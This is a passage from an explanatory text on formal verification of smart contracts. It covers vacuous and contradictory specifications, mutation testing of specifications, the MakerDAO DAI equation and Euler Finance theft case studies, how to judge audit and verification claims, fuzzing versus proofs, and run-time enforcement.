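The simplest broken rule is a vacuous one. This example is adapted from Certora's *Vacuity*, a page of its tutorial:

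```
require x > y;
require y > x;
assert false;
```

A "require" line limits the cases that the prover considers, and an "assert" line states what must be true in all of them. The prover searches for a case that meets the requirements and breaks the assertion. No pair of numbers meets both requirements here, so the prover finds no counterexample and marks the rule as verified, even though the assertion, "false", is never true.

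Contradictions can also arise by accident, from the contract's own requirements. In an example from Certora, a rule has someone deposit money and transfer it to a person with an empty account, then asserts that the recipient has a positive balance. The rule uses the same transaction details for both calls, including the amount of ether sent. The deposit reverts if that amount is zero, and the transfer reverts if it isn't. By default, the prover ignores reverting calls, so it has no cases left to check.

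In the standard defense, as Certora's *Common Pitfalls* describes it, the tool tries to prove each rule twice, the second time with all the assertions replaced by a single "assert false" at the end. The second proof should fail. If it passes, no execution reaches the end of the rule, and the first result is meaningless.

Provers can look for other suspicious patterns too. Certora's tool has four more checks:

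| What the check flags | Example |
|---|---|
| An assertion that is true whatever the code does | x is below 2, or x is at least 2 |
| An invariant that holds in every state, even impossible ones | x · x is at least 0 |
| A condition that never applies, or a conclusion that needs no condition | If a whole number that can't be negative is below 0, it is at least 5 |
| A requirement that excludes nothing new | x is above 3, and x is above 2 |

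The patterns in the table are only warning signs, since some flagged rules are correct. A redundant requirement, for example, is harmless in itself but may be a mistyped version of a necessary one. Certora therefore advises users to start with a basic mode, which checks only for vacuous rules and trivial invariants. According to the manual, the tool runs none of these checks unless the user asks for them.

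Certora's *Checking Specifications* includes a more realistic example of an assertion that can't fail. The rule is supposed to show that a transfer moves something. It saves the recipient's balance before and after the transfer, but then compares the second value with the current balance, which is the same number, and never uses the first. A reader could easily miss this because the variable names suggest the right comparison.

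These sanity checks can show that a rule checks something, but not that it checks enough. For example, a rule that covers only transfers of exactly one unit would pass them all, since at least one case reaches the assertion. Certora says the vacuity check is not a good measure of coverage.

### A specification that accepted broken code

The contradiction may also lie in somebody else's code. CertiK, a blockchain security firm, encountered this while verifying a contract written in Move, a smart contract language. The contract created a new coin on the Aptos blockchain, and its setup function was supposed to give the owner permission to mint more coins. The specification required the owner to have that permission afterwards, and the Move Prover accepted the code.

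To double-check, CertiK's engineers changed one line so that the function destroyed the permission instead of storing it. The prover accepted that too. They then replaced the specification with "ensures false", a condition that no function can satisfy, and the prover still reported success.

The cause was a line in the specification of Aptos's own library. The setup function called library code that compared the caller's address with the address that owned the coin's code. The prover could not yet express the second address, so the library's specification gave it as 0x0, with a note that this was a stopgap. CertiK's contract had already required the caller to be 0x1234. The two addresses could never match, so the prover concluded that setup always fails. The specification only described what is true after setup succeeds, so the prover would have accepted any such description.

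This is worse than the false assumption behind the Uniswap V1 proof, because that proof still held for tokens that never call back, while CertiK's held for no successful run. Dafny (2023), a programming language with a built-in verifier, offers a similar example from ordinary software. The specification requires a search function to return a position strictly between its start and end points. When a program calls the function with start 0 and end 1, no whole number fits. After that call, the verifier accepts any claim, including that a search for 43 found 42.

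CertiK fixed this by deleting the statement about the address, so the prover now assumes that the library might return any address. This is a safer kind of error, because an assumption that allows too many cases may cause false alarms but can't hide a real failure. Aptos later corrected the specification. The Move Prover has an option that searches for contradictory assumptions, but it found this contradiction only when combined with a second option, which treats a function that always fails as a contradiction. CertiK now routinely uses both options but warns that they miss some contradictions. It found this problem by deliberately breaking the code, and it recommends doing so in every verification project.

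### The Fundamental Equation of DAI

A property in a specification can also be false even though it is clearly written and everyone believes it. When MakerDAO's engineers tried to prove the DAI equation, the best-known property of their system, they found that it was false.

Each loan of DAI belongs to a vault, and if the vault's collateral does not cover the loan, the remaining debt becomes the responsibility of the protocol and so of the holders of MKR. All the DAI in existence should therefore match all the debt:

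Σ dai(u) = Σ tab(i, u) + vice

Here dai(u) is the DAI balance of user u, tab(i, u) is the debt of that user's vault with collateral type i, and vice is the unbacked debt. The sums run over all users and all types of collateral. MakerDAO calls this the Fundamental Equation of DAI.

The contract can't check the equation in this form. Borrowers owe a fee that grows continuously, and updating every vault would cost too much gas. Instead, the contract stores two numbers for each type of collateral. One, called rate, is the growth of a debt since the type was introduced. At a fee of 5% a year, it reaches 1.05² = 1.1025 after two years. The other, called Art, is the total debt divided by that rate, so someone who borrows 110.25 DAI at that point adds 100 to Art. With debt standing for the recorded total of all DAI, the equation becomes

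debt = vice + Σ Art(i) · rate(i)

The engineers used Certora's prover to check this version as an invariant, by induction. Barry and Kirstein recount that the prover found a violation in init, the function that introduces a new type of collateral by setting its rate to 1. In the counterexample, debt, vice and the sum were all zero before the call, but the sum was nonzero afterwards. That can happen only if Art was already above zero while the rate was zero, meaning that a supposedly new type of collateral already had loans.

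A counterexample like this can be a false alarm if it starts from a state that the contract can't reach, as with Chuck's 500 tokens. But MakerDAO's engineers, who knew the code well, quickly saw how the contract could reach this one. Another function, fold, changes the rate of an existing collateral type and can set it back to zero. Because init's only safeguard is a check that the rate is zero, it then accepts the old type as new. The table shows this for a collateral type with 100 DAI of loans and no unbacked debt.

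| | Art | Rate | Art × rate | Recorded DAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| After fold resets the rate to zero | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a second call to init | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The equation still holds after the reset, because `fold` adjusts both sides. It fails at the second `init`, which restores the loans without creating any DAI to match.

People had known the equation since at least 2018 and even believed that it was mathematically provable. They were probably thinking of normal operation, in which a rate of zero means that nobody has borrowed anything yet. The equation depends on that unstated fact:

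if rate(i) = 0, then Art(i) = 0

MakerDAO's original verification in K checked one function at a time. `init` behaves as expected on its own, and the problem appears only when it is combined with `fold`.

The engineers could easily have missed the error even with the prover's help. Someone who took the counterexample for a false alarm could have excluded it by adding the unstated fact as an assumption. The prover would then have accepted the equation even though it was false. Barry and Kirstein point out that an attempt to prove the fact, instead of assuming it, would have failed.

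No money was at risk, because only MakerDAO's governance and contracts it trusts can call either function. If they had made these calls, borrowers would have owed more DAI than existed, which might have pushed its price above a dollar and made loans hard to repay. But governance can already do much more damage than this, so MakerDAO delays its decisions to give users time to leave and lets a minority of MKR holders shut the system down. The engineers were confident this was the only way to break the equation, because init needs a rate of zero, borrowing needs a rate above zero, and only fold can lower a rate. They kept the equation and planned to fix the code in future deployments. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) reports that a fuzzer reproduced the violation within minutes.

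MakerDAO's specification was incomplete because it assumed that debt and Art equal the sums they represent. Even a successful proof would not have established the full equation, but one counterexample was still enough to refute it. This is a reason for a team with little time to try proving even a rough version of whatever it most firmly believes about its system.

### Counting the faults that a specification catches

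Mutation testing is a systematic version of CertiK's habit of breaking the code. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The prover then checks each mutant against the original specification. A mutant that fails the check is killed, and one that passes survives. According to *Using Gambit with the Prover*, Certora's guide to its mutation tool, a surviving mutant may mean that the specification is vacuous or not rigorous enough.

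The method was in use for smart contracts by 2019, when *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* used mutants to spot-check both a contract's specification and the prover. The prover's only output was whether the proof had succeeded. If a bug had made it accept everything, it would have accepted the mutants too.

The toy vault has six lines that change a number, and each can be altered by swapping "rises" and "falls". Its original invariant was that the sum of balances never exceeds total supply. The table also covers a stricter invariant, that the two are equal.

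| Mutant | Sum of balances | Total supply | "Sum never exceeds supply" | "Sum equals supply" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deposit lowers the balance | falls by a | rises by a | survives | killed |
| deposit lowers the supply | rises by a | falls by a | killed | killed |
| withdraw raises the balance | rises by a | falls by a | killed | killed |
| withdraw raises the supply | falls by a | rises by a | survives | killed |
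| move raises the sender's balance | rises by 2a | unchanged | killed | killed |
| move lowers the recipient's balance | falls by 2a | unchanged | survives | killed |

The original invariant catches three of the six mutants. One of the three it misses reduces a customer's balance when they make a deposit. The stricter invariant catches all six, so mutation testing led to a better specification.

But the vault with a perfect score still lets Bob take Alice's money. The original code lacks the check on the caller, so no mutant can remove it. Mutation testing can reveal what the code does correctly but the specification fails to require, not what both leave out. Dexter had an omission of the second kind, and its detailed functional specification might well have scored highly.

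The best published figures come from Ji and Xu's *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*. They tested the Diem Payment Network, a contract written in Move for payments on Meta's planned blockchain. A team of specialists had written its extensive specification. Ji and Xu found 404 places where their tool could alter the code, made a random change at each, and also tried combinations of up to three changes. Only 16 altered versions still passed verification, so the specification caught at least 96% of the single changes.

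The 96% catch rate does not measure how serious the surviving mutants were. One of them changed the sequence number that each account attaches to its transactions. The original code adds 1 to this number after every transaction so that nobody can submit an old transaction again, but the mutant added 0. The prover accepted it, although it would have exposed accounts to replay attacks, in which someone repeats a payment that the owner approved only once.

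Someone also has to decide which surviving mutants matter. Ji and Xu used the project's ordinary tests to help, reasoning that different people wrote the code, the specification and the tests and were unlikely to make the same mistake. If a mutant passes the proof but fails a test, as with the sequence number, the specification has almost certainly missed something that somebody wanted. If it passes both, a person has to review it. Eight of the 16 survivors failed a test, four of them only after the project improved its tests. Manual review of the other eight found five real omissions and three harmless changes, one of which replaced "at least" with "more than" where both gave zero. In all, the project fixed 13 gaps in its specification.

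Larger programs have too many possible mutants to try, and each proof can take a long time. For S2N, Amazon's encryption library, the tests finish in seconds but verification takes tens of minutes. Ji and Xu therefore borrowed a technique from fuzzing. Their tool keeps the mutants that cause the fewest verification errors and alters those further, so that each generation comes closer to passing. It found 21 blind spots in S2N's specification.

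These were mature projects, and other researchers report similar problems. *IronSpec* led to the discovery of ten specification bugs in six real verified codebases, with at least one in each. It combines mutation with automatic sanity checks and small proofs that test what a specification implies. In *Proofs and Intuitions*, Feng and Sergey (2026) tested specifications from leading benchmarks for verified code on generated inputs and found that 10% permitted results they should have ruled out.

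The same technique exposes weak tests. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) describes how mutants led to the discovery of a vulnerability in Arkis, a DeFi protocol, that would have let attackers drain funds. Coverage figures had not revealed it, because they count the lines that tests run, not whether the tests would fail on a wrong result.

### Paying for rules that catch planted bugs

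Certora has used planted bugs to help decide payouts in a specification-writing contest. Code4rena's *Blockswap Formal Verification Contest with Certora* (2023) describes the two-week contest, which had a $30,000 prize pool. Specification rules that exposed real bugs were to earn 55% of the money, rules that caught bugs planted by Certora 35%, and basic participation 10%. If nobody found a real bug, the share for planted bugs would rise to 78%.

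Several details of the contest guarded against cheating and self-deception. Entrants could see some of the planted bugs, but Certora revealed the rest only after the deadline, so nobody could write rules to fit them. A specification also had to pass on the original code, because otherwise a rule that always fails would have caught every bug. Entrants had to run the sanity checks, and the organizers recommended that they plant a bug of their own for each rule. The reward for a bug fell as more people caught it. A serious real bug was worth 4 points to a single finder, but three finders would get 1.08 points each.

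By 2025 the emphasis had shifted toward coverage. In a $20,000 contest for Blend, a lending protocol, Certora (2025) allotted $14,000 to rules with good coverage, which it judged with undisclosed mutants, and $4,000 to rules that found real bugs. This rewards thorough specifications even when the code is sound, which seems right, because the next version of the code may not be. But judging rules by mutants rewards entrants for specifying what the code already does, so an entrant could score well without asking whether the code should do it.

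### What developers think a specification is for

The Diem specification has been the subject of a second study that makes its high catch rate look less impressive. Xu, in *Not All Move Specifications Are Created Equal*, followed how experienced programmers who were new to formal verification went about writing it. They had three different ideas of what a specification was:

- a contract between the code and its users about what each function does
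- an extension of the type system, for instance a rule that an account's balance is always positive
- a description of the states the whole system may be in and the changes it may make

All three are defensible, but they lead to different kinds of specification, and a team that does not discuss them can end up with plenty of one kind and little of another. Diem's specification had 8,372 lines, about five for every seven lines of code, and its promoters repeatedly called it extensive. Xu estimates that about 800 of those lines protect the most important safety properties, such as who may do what. Another 500 or so help the prover check those properties. Most of the rest describe internal functions and largely repeat the code in another notation.

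Xu considers the repetition a trap because it adds lines of specification but hardly any assurance. The useful lines state a requirement without prescribing how the code meets it. If one line of specification constrains ten lines of code, a reviewer has only a tenth as much to read and judge. These lines also last longer. Diem's early specifications changed almost in step with the code, while the later rules about the whole system stayed fairly stable.

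A specification that repeats the code line by line will catch nearly every mutant, since any change to the code makes the two disagree. It can therefore get a higher mutation score than a short list of requirements that would have been far more useful for finding a flaw like Dexter's. So while a low score is good evidence that something is missing from the specification, a high score may mean only that the specification copies the code.

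Repeating the code in a detailed description still has some value, since comparing the two exposed several errors in Dexter before its release. Xu accepts this argument only if different people write the code and the description independently, which nobody can confirm from the proof.

### Proofs about the specification

Sorensen lists "Can we trust your spec?" among the common objections to formal verification, and has proposed an answer called a metaspecification. This is a specification of a specification. Instead of proving something about the code, the verifier proves that every contract that meets the specification S must also have some further property P:

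for every contract C: if C meets S, then P holds of C

The code for the vault's move function matched its functional specification exactly. But the ownership rule, that no call may lower the balance of anyone but the caller, can't be proved from that specification, because it permits Bob to move Alice's 70 units. Trying to prove the rule from the specification doesn't require any code, so a verifier can find this flaw before the code is written. Once the specification requires the caller to be the sender, the rule can be proved for move, and any implementation of move that meets the corrected specification also follows the rule.

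Sorensen has applied the idea to one contract, an experimental pool for trading tokenized carbon credits. Runtime Verification had already used the same structure, before it was named, in its paper proofs about Dexter 2. The first version of Dexter had no such proof, and a proof about ownership would have failed for its functional specification.

*IronSpec* holds that specifications by their nature can't be proven correct. This remains true with the metaspecification, which proves only that S implies P. P is itself a specification that somebody wrote, and it may be wrong or incomplete. One could write a third specification to check P, but that one would need checking too.

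Adding a level is worthwhile if the new statement is easier to judge than the old one. A sentence about who can lose money is much easier to judge than the 775 lines of Dexter's specification, because depositors could read it and say whether it is what they want. A third level would add little. In practice, the regress therefore stops at statements that the people with money at stake can understand and accept.

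Those people can still be mistaken about whether such a statement is true. The DAI equation was short and famous, and the experts who accepted it were wrong about their own system. A prover can correct that kind of mistake but can't detect that a specification states the wrong requirement, so at least one person who did not write the specification should check it for that. Certora (2022) suggested that auditors do this, and cited published research showing that even experienced users can make many mistakes.

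## Judging a claim that a contract is audited or verified

Most depositors see a sentence on a website and never read the specification. The lending protocol Euler, for example, said on its audits page that "top security firms" had reviewed and audited it, and named Halborn, Solidified, ZK Labs, Certora and Sherlock. DeFiSafety (2023), a service that rates protocols, recorded that Euler had "undergone formal verification by Certora", that tests covered 98% of its code and that it offered a $1 million bug bounty. On March 13, 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from Euler.

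Those statements were accurate but incomplete. The attacker used a function that Euler had added after nearly all the reviews, and the one firm that had examined it missed the flaw.

### The function without a health check

Euler's users borrowed against their deposits. An account was healthy if its collateral, after a safety margin, covered its debt. Otherwise it was open to liquidation. The protocol therefore needed this property:

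> If an account is healthy before an operation, and prices do not change, it is healthy afterwards.

Each function that changed a balance was supposed to end by calling `checkLiquidity`, which reverted the transaction if the account had become unhealthy. Stephens, who runs the security firm Veridise, lists deposits, withdrawals and transfers among the operations that made this call. `donateToReserves` did not call `checkLiquidity`, although it let users give collateral to the protocol's reserves, which reduced their collateral but not their debt.

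Suppose, ignoring the margin, that an account has collateral worth 100 and a debt of 90. A withdrawal of 50 reverts because it would leave only 50 in collateral against the debt. Euler allowed a donation of 50, even though it leaves the account in the same state.

In its report on the theft, Euler Finance said the flaw was easy to miss partly because no ordinary user would want to make such a donation. But the liquidation discount grew to as much as 20% as an account's health fell. The attacker used a second account to liquidate the first, gained more from the discount than the donation had cost, and left Euler with the uncovered debt.

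Euler launched in December 2021 without the `donateToReserves` function. Some months later, a researcher reported a smaller bug through the bounty program. An internal exchange rate had no proper starting value in a new market, so somebody could steal the first deposit. Euler's fix did not work for some existing markets, so the developers added `donateToReserves` to correct the rate there. The upgrade was in place by July 2022. After the theft, the attacker returned the assets over three weeks. By the end of that period, a rise in the price of ether had brought their value to about $240 million.

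### Seven questions

A reader can test a claim like Euler's with the questions below. The answers should be in the reviewer's report, so a claim that doesn't link to a report gives little reason to trust the contract.

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which version of the code? | A commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code, and confirmation that the project deployed that code |
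| Which contracts? | A list of what the reviewers examined and what they left out |
| Which properties? | Each property in plain words and in the prover's language |
| Which assumptions? | What the proof takes for granted about tokens, prices and operators |
| Which simplifications and time-outs? | The functions that engineers replaced or skipped, and the rules that gave no result |
| Who wrote the properties? | Names, and their relationship to the people who wrote the code |
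| What has changed since? | A dated list of upgrades and the review of each one |

Some projects and reviewers make clear which version of the code was checked. ChainSecurity's *Aave V4*, an audit of another lending protocol, lists five versions of the code from October 2025 to January 2026, each with its hash. Centrifuge, a platform for tokenized assets, lists a "Deployment verification" separately from the code reviews of the same release. For Euler, the dates in DeFiSafety's list, Euler Finance's *Euler smart contracts co-audited by Solidified and ZK Labs* (2021) and Euler's account of the theft are enough to answer the question about versions.

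| Date | Reviewer | Work | Covered the donation function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2021 | Solidified and ZK Labs | Audit before launch | No |
| June 2021 | Halborn | Audit before launch | No |
| October 2021 | Certora | Formal verification | No |
| December 2021 | Sherlock | Audit before launch | No |
| March 2022 | Omniscia | Selected contracts | No |
| By July 2022 | Sherlock | The upgrade that added the function | Yes |

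After the theft, the security firm Hacken pointed out that six other companies had audited Euler. But only the last review in the table could have caught the flaw.

It matters which contracts a firm examined. Omniscia counts as one of Euler's six auditors, but none of the reviews attributed to it covered the whole protocol. Omniscia said after the theft that it had audited only the connection to Chainlink, a price oracle, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). Euler's audits page credits the firm with reviewing contracts for distributing tokens, and DeFiSafety credits it with reviewing three contracts.

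Neither Euler's page nor DeFiSafety's entry names any property that Certora proved. The developer anajuliabit (2023) reports in *Euler Incident POC* that Euler's own code repository listed invariants, including one that no action may leave an account unhealthy. Somebody at Euler had therefore chosen the right property, which casts doubt on the claim by Ethernal, a maker of blockchain tools, that the health check is not obvious to a specification's writer. But according to anajuliabit, nobody had written a test for it. Hacken adds that the tests of the donation function did not cover donating after borrowing.

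A plain-language description of a proved property also needs careful reading. Certora later proved an account-health invariant for Euler's second version. Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* describes it as the rule that a user's health should change only if their balances or the prices of their assets do. Read literally, this rule permits the donation used in the 2023 theft, because the donation changed the user's balance. Sagiv and colleagues quote a news article with a stronger wording, that accounts "stay healthy under all conditions", and a claim that such a proof would have prevented the theft. Only the stronger wording supports that claim, so a reader would have to check the formal rule to judge it.

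"All conditions" can't be right either, because a fall in prices can make any borrower's account unhealthy, so the proof has to rest on assumptions. Certora's *The Most Comprehensive Formal Verification On Sui* (2026) states them for a similar proof about Suilend, a lending protocol on the Sui blockchain. A healthy position stays healthy after any user operation as long as prices and interest have not moved. Maple, another lending protocol, publishes its invariants with the conditions for each one in brackets. Assumptions about prices played no part in Euler's loss, since Stephens notes that every valuation was correct.

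Besides summaries and time-outs, Trail of Bits lists two other ways a proof can cover less than the running code. Engineers may rewrite the code to suit the tool, or have the prover check only a fixed number of iterations of a loop. A report should list the rules that each of these affected. In its report on Aave's second version, Certora (2020) wrote that it had verified the bug fixes "up to limitations of the Certora Prover", which means little unless the reader can find out what those limitations were.

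Aave's and Certora's teams wrote the rules for that project together. When a reviewer helps decide what to check, it also matters what the reviewer loses by being wrong. Sherlock both audited and insured Euler, so Euler believed the firm had a strong incentive to review the upgrade properly. Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that Sherlock took responsibility for missing the flaw and agreed to pay $4.5 million. That is a large sum for an auditor but only about 2% of what the attacker took.

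Asking what had changed since the reviews would have helped Euler's depositors most. An upgrade is hard to review in isolation. Stephens explains that the missing check was visible in the new function, but its danger depended on the older rules for borrowing and liquidation. A reviewer who examines only the changed lines may never read those rules.

A written specification makes it easier to check a contract again after an upgrade, because a prover tests an invariant against every function, including new ones. Running an account-health invariant on Euler's upgraded code should have returned the donation as a counterexample. A much simpler tool would also have worked. Stephens describes a detector that flags any function that can change a user's balance without calling `checkLiquidity`. In Euler's token contract, it flags only `donateToReserves`. Veridise sells this kind of tool and wrote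 about it with hindsight, but Euler's other functions already followed the rule.

### Contracts that lists call verified

The word "verified" has several meanings. On Etherscan, it means that the published source code compiles to the bytecode on the blockchain, so even a thief's contract can be verified. Some writers use the word for ordinary audits. Chainscore Labs describes auditors as verifying a contract's logic, and concludes from the Euler theft that "verifying individual smart contracts is insufficient". The reviewer's name doesn't show which kind of check was done either, since Certora lists manual reviews alongside formal verifications.

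Many online lists of verified contracts that failed include the Nomad, Wormhole and Poly Network bridges. Nobody appears to have published a formal proof of the code involved in any of these thefts, so the thefts are not evidence about proofs. A proof might not have helped Nomad anyway. *SoK* (Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues, 2025) traces its $190 million loss to an upgrade in which somebody called a setup function with the wrong argument, after which the bridge treated every message as valid. A proof about the code would have had to assume that the argument was right or include a check that rejected a wrong one.

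Euler is a less clear-cut case. DeFiSafety dates Certora's verification to October 31, 2021, and reports that it found three high-severity, four medium-severity and two low-severity problems. This is good second-hand evidence that verification took place, but Euler added the faulty function the following year. The theft shows the risk of changing code after a proof, but it does not show that a proof or its specification failed.

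### Statistics on audits and losses

Halborn, one of Euler's auditors, studied the 100 biggest DeFi thefts from 2014 to 2024, which totaled $10.77 billion. Of the hacked projects, 20% had been audited, and they accounted for 10.8% of the losses. These figures can't show on their own how well audits protect projects, because the sample contains only victims. Measuring that also requires knowing how much money audited and unaudited projects held.

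Let s be the audited projects' share of the losses and m their share of all the money at risk. The loss per dollar in audited projects, divided by the loss per dollar in unaudited ones, is

(s / m) / ((1 − s) / (1 − m))

With s at 10.8%, the result depends entirely on m:

| Share of money in audited projects (m) | Loss per dollar, audited compared with unaudited |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 times as high |
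| 10.8% | The same |
| 50% | About one-eighth |
| 90% | About one-seventy-fourth |

Halborn's summary gives no value for m. It may well be high, since large projects can afford audits, but that is a guess. The sample has other problems. It starts a year before Ethereum launched, and 47% of the losses came from compromised accounts, which a review of contract code does not address. In an earlier edition, Halborn reported that 20% of the hacked projects had been audited but labeled only 39% "not audited", which leaves 41% unexplained.

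*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) uses a better design that includes projects nobody hacked. The researchers linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to thousands of protocols launched from January 2020 to January 2025, and compiled a database of more than 300 thefts. In the raw comparison, audited protocols were more likely to suffer a theft. This may be because riskier and more complex projects are more likely to buy audits; the audits themselves probably don't cause thefts.

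To correct for this, the researchers compared audited protocols with unaudited ones that had similar measured characteristics. They also used an FBI warning about DeFi thefts as an outside event that raised demand for audits. Simply having an audit was still not reliably associated with lower risk, but bounty programs and audits by leading firms were. The researchers caution that no observational method can fully remove the selection problem. They also define leading firms by reputation and market share, so the result does not show what those firms do differently. Smart contract auditors need no license and have no agreed standards.

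The study's main measure is whether a firm audited the protocol before launch. Euler therefore counts as audited by a leading firm, Halborn, even though the vulnerable function was added later. Such results reflect how projects use audits, including how they change the code afterwards, so they may understate how well an audit protects the version it covers.

The share of losses caused by contract flaws also depends on which losses are counted. Hacken's industry-wide figures attribute 12.8% of losses in 2025 to contract vulnerabilities and 53% to failures of access control. For DeFi protocols alone, Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* reports that infrastructure failures such as stolen keys fell from 30.7% of losses in 2022 to 10.3% in 2025, while flaws in the logic of individual protocols made up a growing share of the rest. Exchanges account for much of the difference, since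 a single theft from Bybit came to $1.5 billion. Contract reviews therefore matter much more to a depositor in a DeFi protocol than the industry-wide figures suggest.

Rezaei and colleagues examined 50 of the costliest attacks on Ethereum and related networks between 2022 and early 2025, with losses of $1.09 billion. They traced 28% of the attacks to coding weaknesses such as reentrancy. The rest were split equally among flawed economic design or protocol logic, failures in upgrades and governance, and outside dependencies. Tools that look only for known coding weaknesses could therefore have caught at most roughly 28% of the attacks in this sample. The limit would be lower for thefts in general, because the sample excluded thefts that involved no contract vulnerability.

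That limit does not apply to tools that check properties written for a particular protocol. The invariant in Euler's repository forbade what the donation function allowed, which suggests that the code did not do what was intended. Rezaei and colleagues instead present Euler as a case in which the code ran exactly as intended and the design was wrong. Ethernal cites a test in which PropertyGPT, a tool that generates properties with a language model, detected 17 of 24 past attacks. This is encouraging, but a test on known attacks does not show whether a team would have noticed the right warning among any false ones.

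### Proof or fuzzing

In 2024, Trail of Bits, which relies mainly on fuzzing, tested the claim that formal verification finds bugs that fuzzing can't. It used its own fuzzer, Echidna, to look for two bugs that verifiers had widely advertised. Echidna found one of them, the violation of the DAI equation, in less than a minute.

The other was in Compound III, a lending protocol. The contract used a row of 16 bits, one for each asset, to record which collateral assets an account held. To look up an asset, it used a mask, a row of bits with a 1 in that asset's position. But the mask had only eight bits, so for assets in the upper half of the row it was all zeros, and the contract skipped them when it added up the collateral. If a borrower owed $5,000 and had $1,000 in the third asset and $9,000 in the tenth, the contract would count only the $1,000 and let someone liquidate a sound account.

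Certora had found this bug with its prover. Trail of Bits wrote a test requiring that, for each asset, the collateral counted for all users equal the recorded total. The test failed within minutes when Echidna made random deposits.

The experiment shows that these two bugs could be found without a prover. It is weaker evidence about unknown bugs, because Trail of Bits already knew which properties would fail and built small test setups around them, with a limited number of users in Compound's case. Two bugs are also a small sample, chosen by a company that was promoting its own fuzzing-based service. Still, Trail of Bits reported having trouble finding any public examples of bugs that only formal verification had uncovered, which is a fair challenge to companies that sell proofs.

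The verifiers' best reply is that fuzzing can't show that a bug is absent. If a fraction p of all inputs triggers a bug, the chance that n independent random inputs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in a billion triggers a bug, a million random runs will miss it 99.9% of the time. Good fuzzers do better because they use the results of earlier runs to choose new inputs. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random either, and needs only one that works. A completed proof covers every possible input, provided its assumptions hold.

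Verifiers can also point to bugs that they found by trying to prove something. One of Certora's findings at Suilend concerned liquidation. A liquidator repays an amount r of an account's debt D and takes collateral worth r(1 + b), where b is a bonus. If the collateral was worth C, the ratio of debt to collateral changes from D / C to

(D − r) / (C − r(1 + b))

Liquidation is supposed to lower this ratio, but it raises it whenever D / C is greater than 1 / (1 + b), which is about 91% for a bonus of 10%. In the example below, each account has collateral worth 100, and the liquidator repays 50 and takes 55.

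| Debt before | Ratio before | Debt after | Collateral after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85% | 35 | 45 | 78% |
| 95 | 95% | 45 | 45 | 100% |

The second account is worse off even though the contract transferred the correct amounts. Certora found the problem when it tried to prove that liquidation always improves the ratio. The fix was to limit the bonus according to the account's condition. Certora says that none of its findings put funds at immediate risk. A fuzzer could probably have found this fault too, once somebody had stated the property, because it affects every account above the threshold.

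The reviews of Uniswap's fourth version suggest that no single method or firm is enough. Uniswap hired four firms, and Certora's *Uniswap v4 Audits* (2025) describes three of their findings. While attempting a proof, Certora found a medium-severity mismatch between a pool's price and the price step the contract had recorded for it. OpenZeppelin found the critical bug: the contract could credit one deposit twice on the Celo blockchain, because the native currency there is also an ERC-20 token. Trail of Bits found a low-severity problem with collecting fees during a swap.

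Advocates of formal verification and fuzzing disagree less than their marketing suggests. Schaffranek (2024), in *Formal Verification vs Fuzzing*, summed up a panel that included Certora and Trail of Bits as "Do both". Runtime Verification's *The Engineered Chaos Bugs Fear* recommends fuzzing but acknowledges that it doesn't prove correctness. Trail of Bits accepts that proofs can add confidence after a team has fuzzed many invariants and knows which of the remaining ones are worth proving. It estimates that writing good invariants is 80% of the work, and Certora similarly writes in its account of Suilend that "choosing what to prove is most of the work."

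Fuzzing before proving makes sense for most teams, because a fuzzer can quickly expose a false property before anyone spends weeks trying to prove it. For someone judging a claim, the list of properties matters more than the name of the method. They then need to know which properties were proved and which only passed fuzzing.

### Vendors' promises and their reports

When Certora (2025) made its prover freely available in February 2025, it gave the example of a rule that no user can withdraw more than they have deposited and rightfully earned. It wrote that proving such a rule "ensures that the protocol can never be hacked" through a bug of that kind. It also named Balancer among the projects whose money the tool had secured. Nine months later, thieves robbed Balancer's stable pools through a flaw that the proved rules did not cover. Certora did write in the same announcement that the guarantee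 applies to "all formalized rulesets", but a customer could easily miss this qualification.

Certora words its reports more carefully. In those for Aave and Balancer's stable pools, it limits its claims to the formal rules. Auditors write similar qualifications. ChainSecurity's *Euler Vault Kit*, a review of part of Euler's second version, reports "a high level of security" but notes that audits are "time-boxed and cannot uncover all vulnerabilities".

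Projects tend to repeat an audit's praise and leave out its warning. In *Euler Announces Security Audit by Halborn*, published before its first launch, Euler Finance promised a "secure and decentralised experience" on the strength of its audits. It has described its second version more cautiously, telling readers that no security process removes the risk, even though it did much more to secure that version. Euler spent about $4 million on security, had Certora's engineers work with its developers for six months, and counts more than 60 reviews by over 16 firms. It also put about $3.5 million into live contracts and invited people to take it, and after 13 days nobody had managed to.

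A depositor could not have learned much about Euler's first version from the number of reviews, because a single function was enough to cause the loss. Some reviewers also decline to call the code audited. In its report on Euler's second version, yAudit stated that it did not "represent nor imply to third parties that the code has been audited". Depositors are third parties, so the word "audited" on a project's website is the project's claim and may not be the auditor's.

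## Enforcing properties after deployment and limiting losses

A contract that has passed every review may still contain a flaw, and if its code is immutable, nobody can repair it. Developers can prepare for this before launch by having the contract check its own properties during every transaction, limiting how fast money can leave, or giving somebody the power to stop the contract.

### Checking a property during each transaction

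With run-time enforcement, the contract checks a property during a transaction and reverts the transaction if the property fails, so an attacker who violates the property gets nothing.

Such a check would have stopped the nested sales that OpenZeppelin demonstrated on Uniswap V1. Suppose each sale had to end with the product of the exchange's ether and tokens at least as high as when it began. The last of the 20 sales to start is the first to finish, and it passes. The next to finish fails because the exchange holds 14% more tokens than when that sale began, but two payments have cut its ether by 12.7%. The product is about 0.4% too low, so the whole transaction reverts.

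The proof about V1 had to assume that tokens never call back. The check tests the actual result of a transaction, so it requires only that the token report its balances correctly. Comparing two numbers in one transaction is also far easier than reasoning about all possible transactions.

Every user pays gas for a run-time check, and some properties, such as the sum of all balances, cost too much to compute each time. A mistake in the property also does more harm in a live contract, where it blocks customers, than during a proof, where it wastes engineers' time. Developers also have to put the check everywhere it is needed. Euler's `checkLiquidity` was a run-time check, but the thief used a function that did not call it.

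### "Spec is law"

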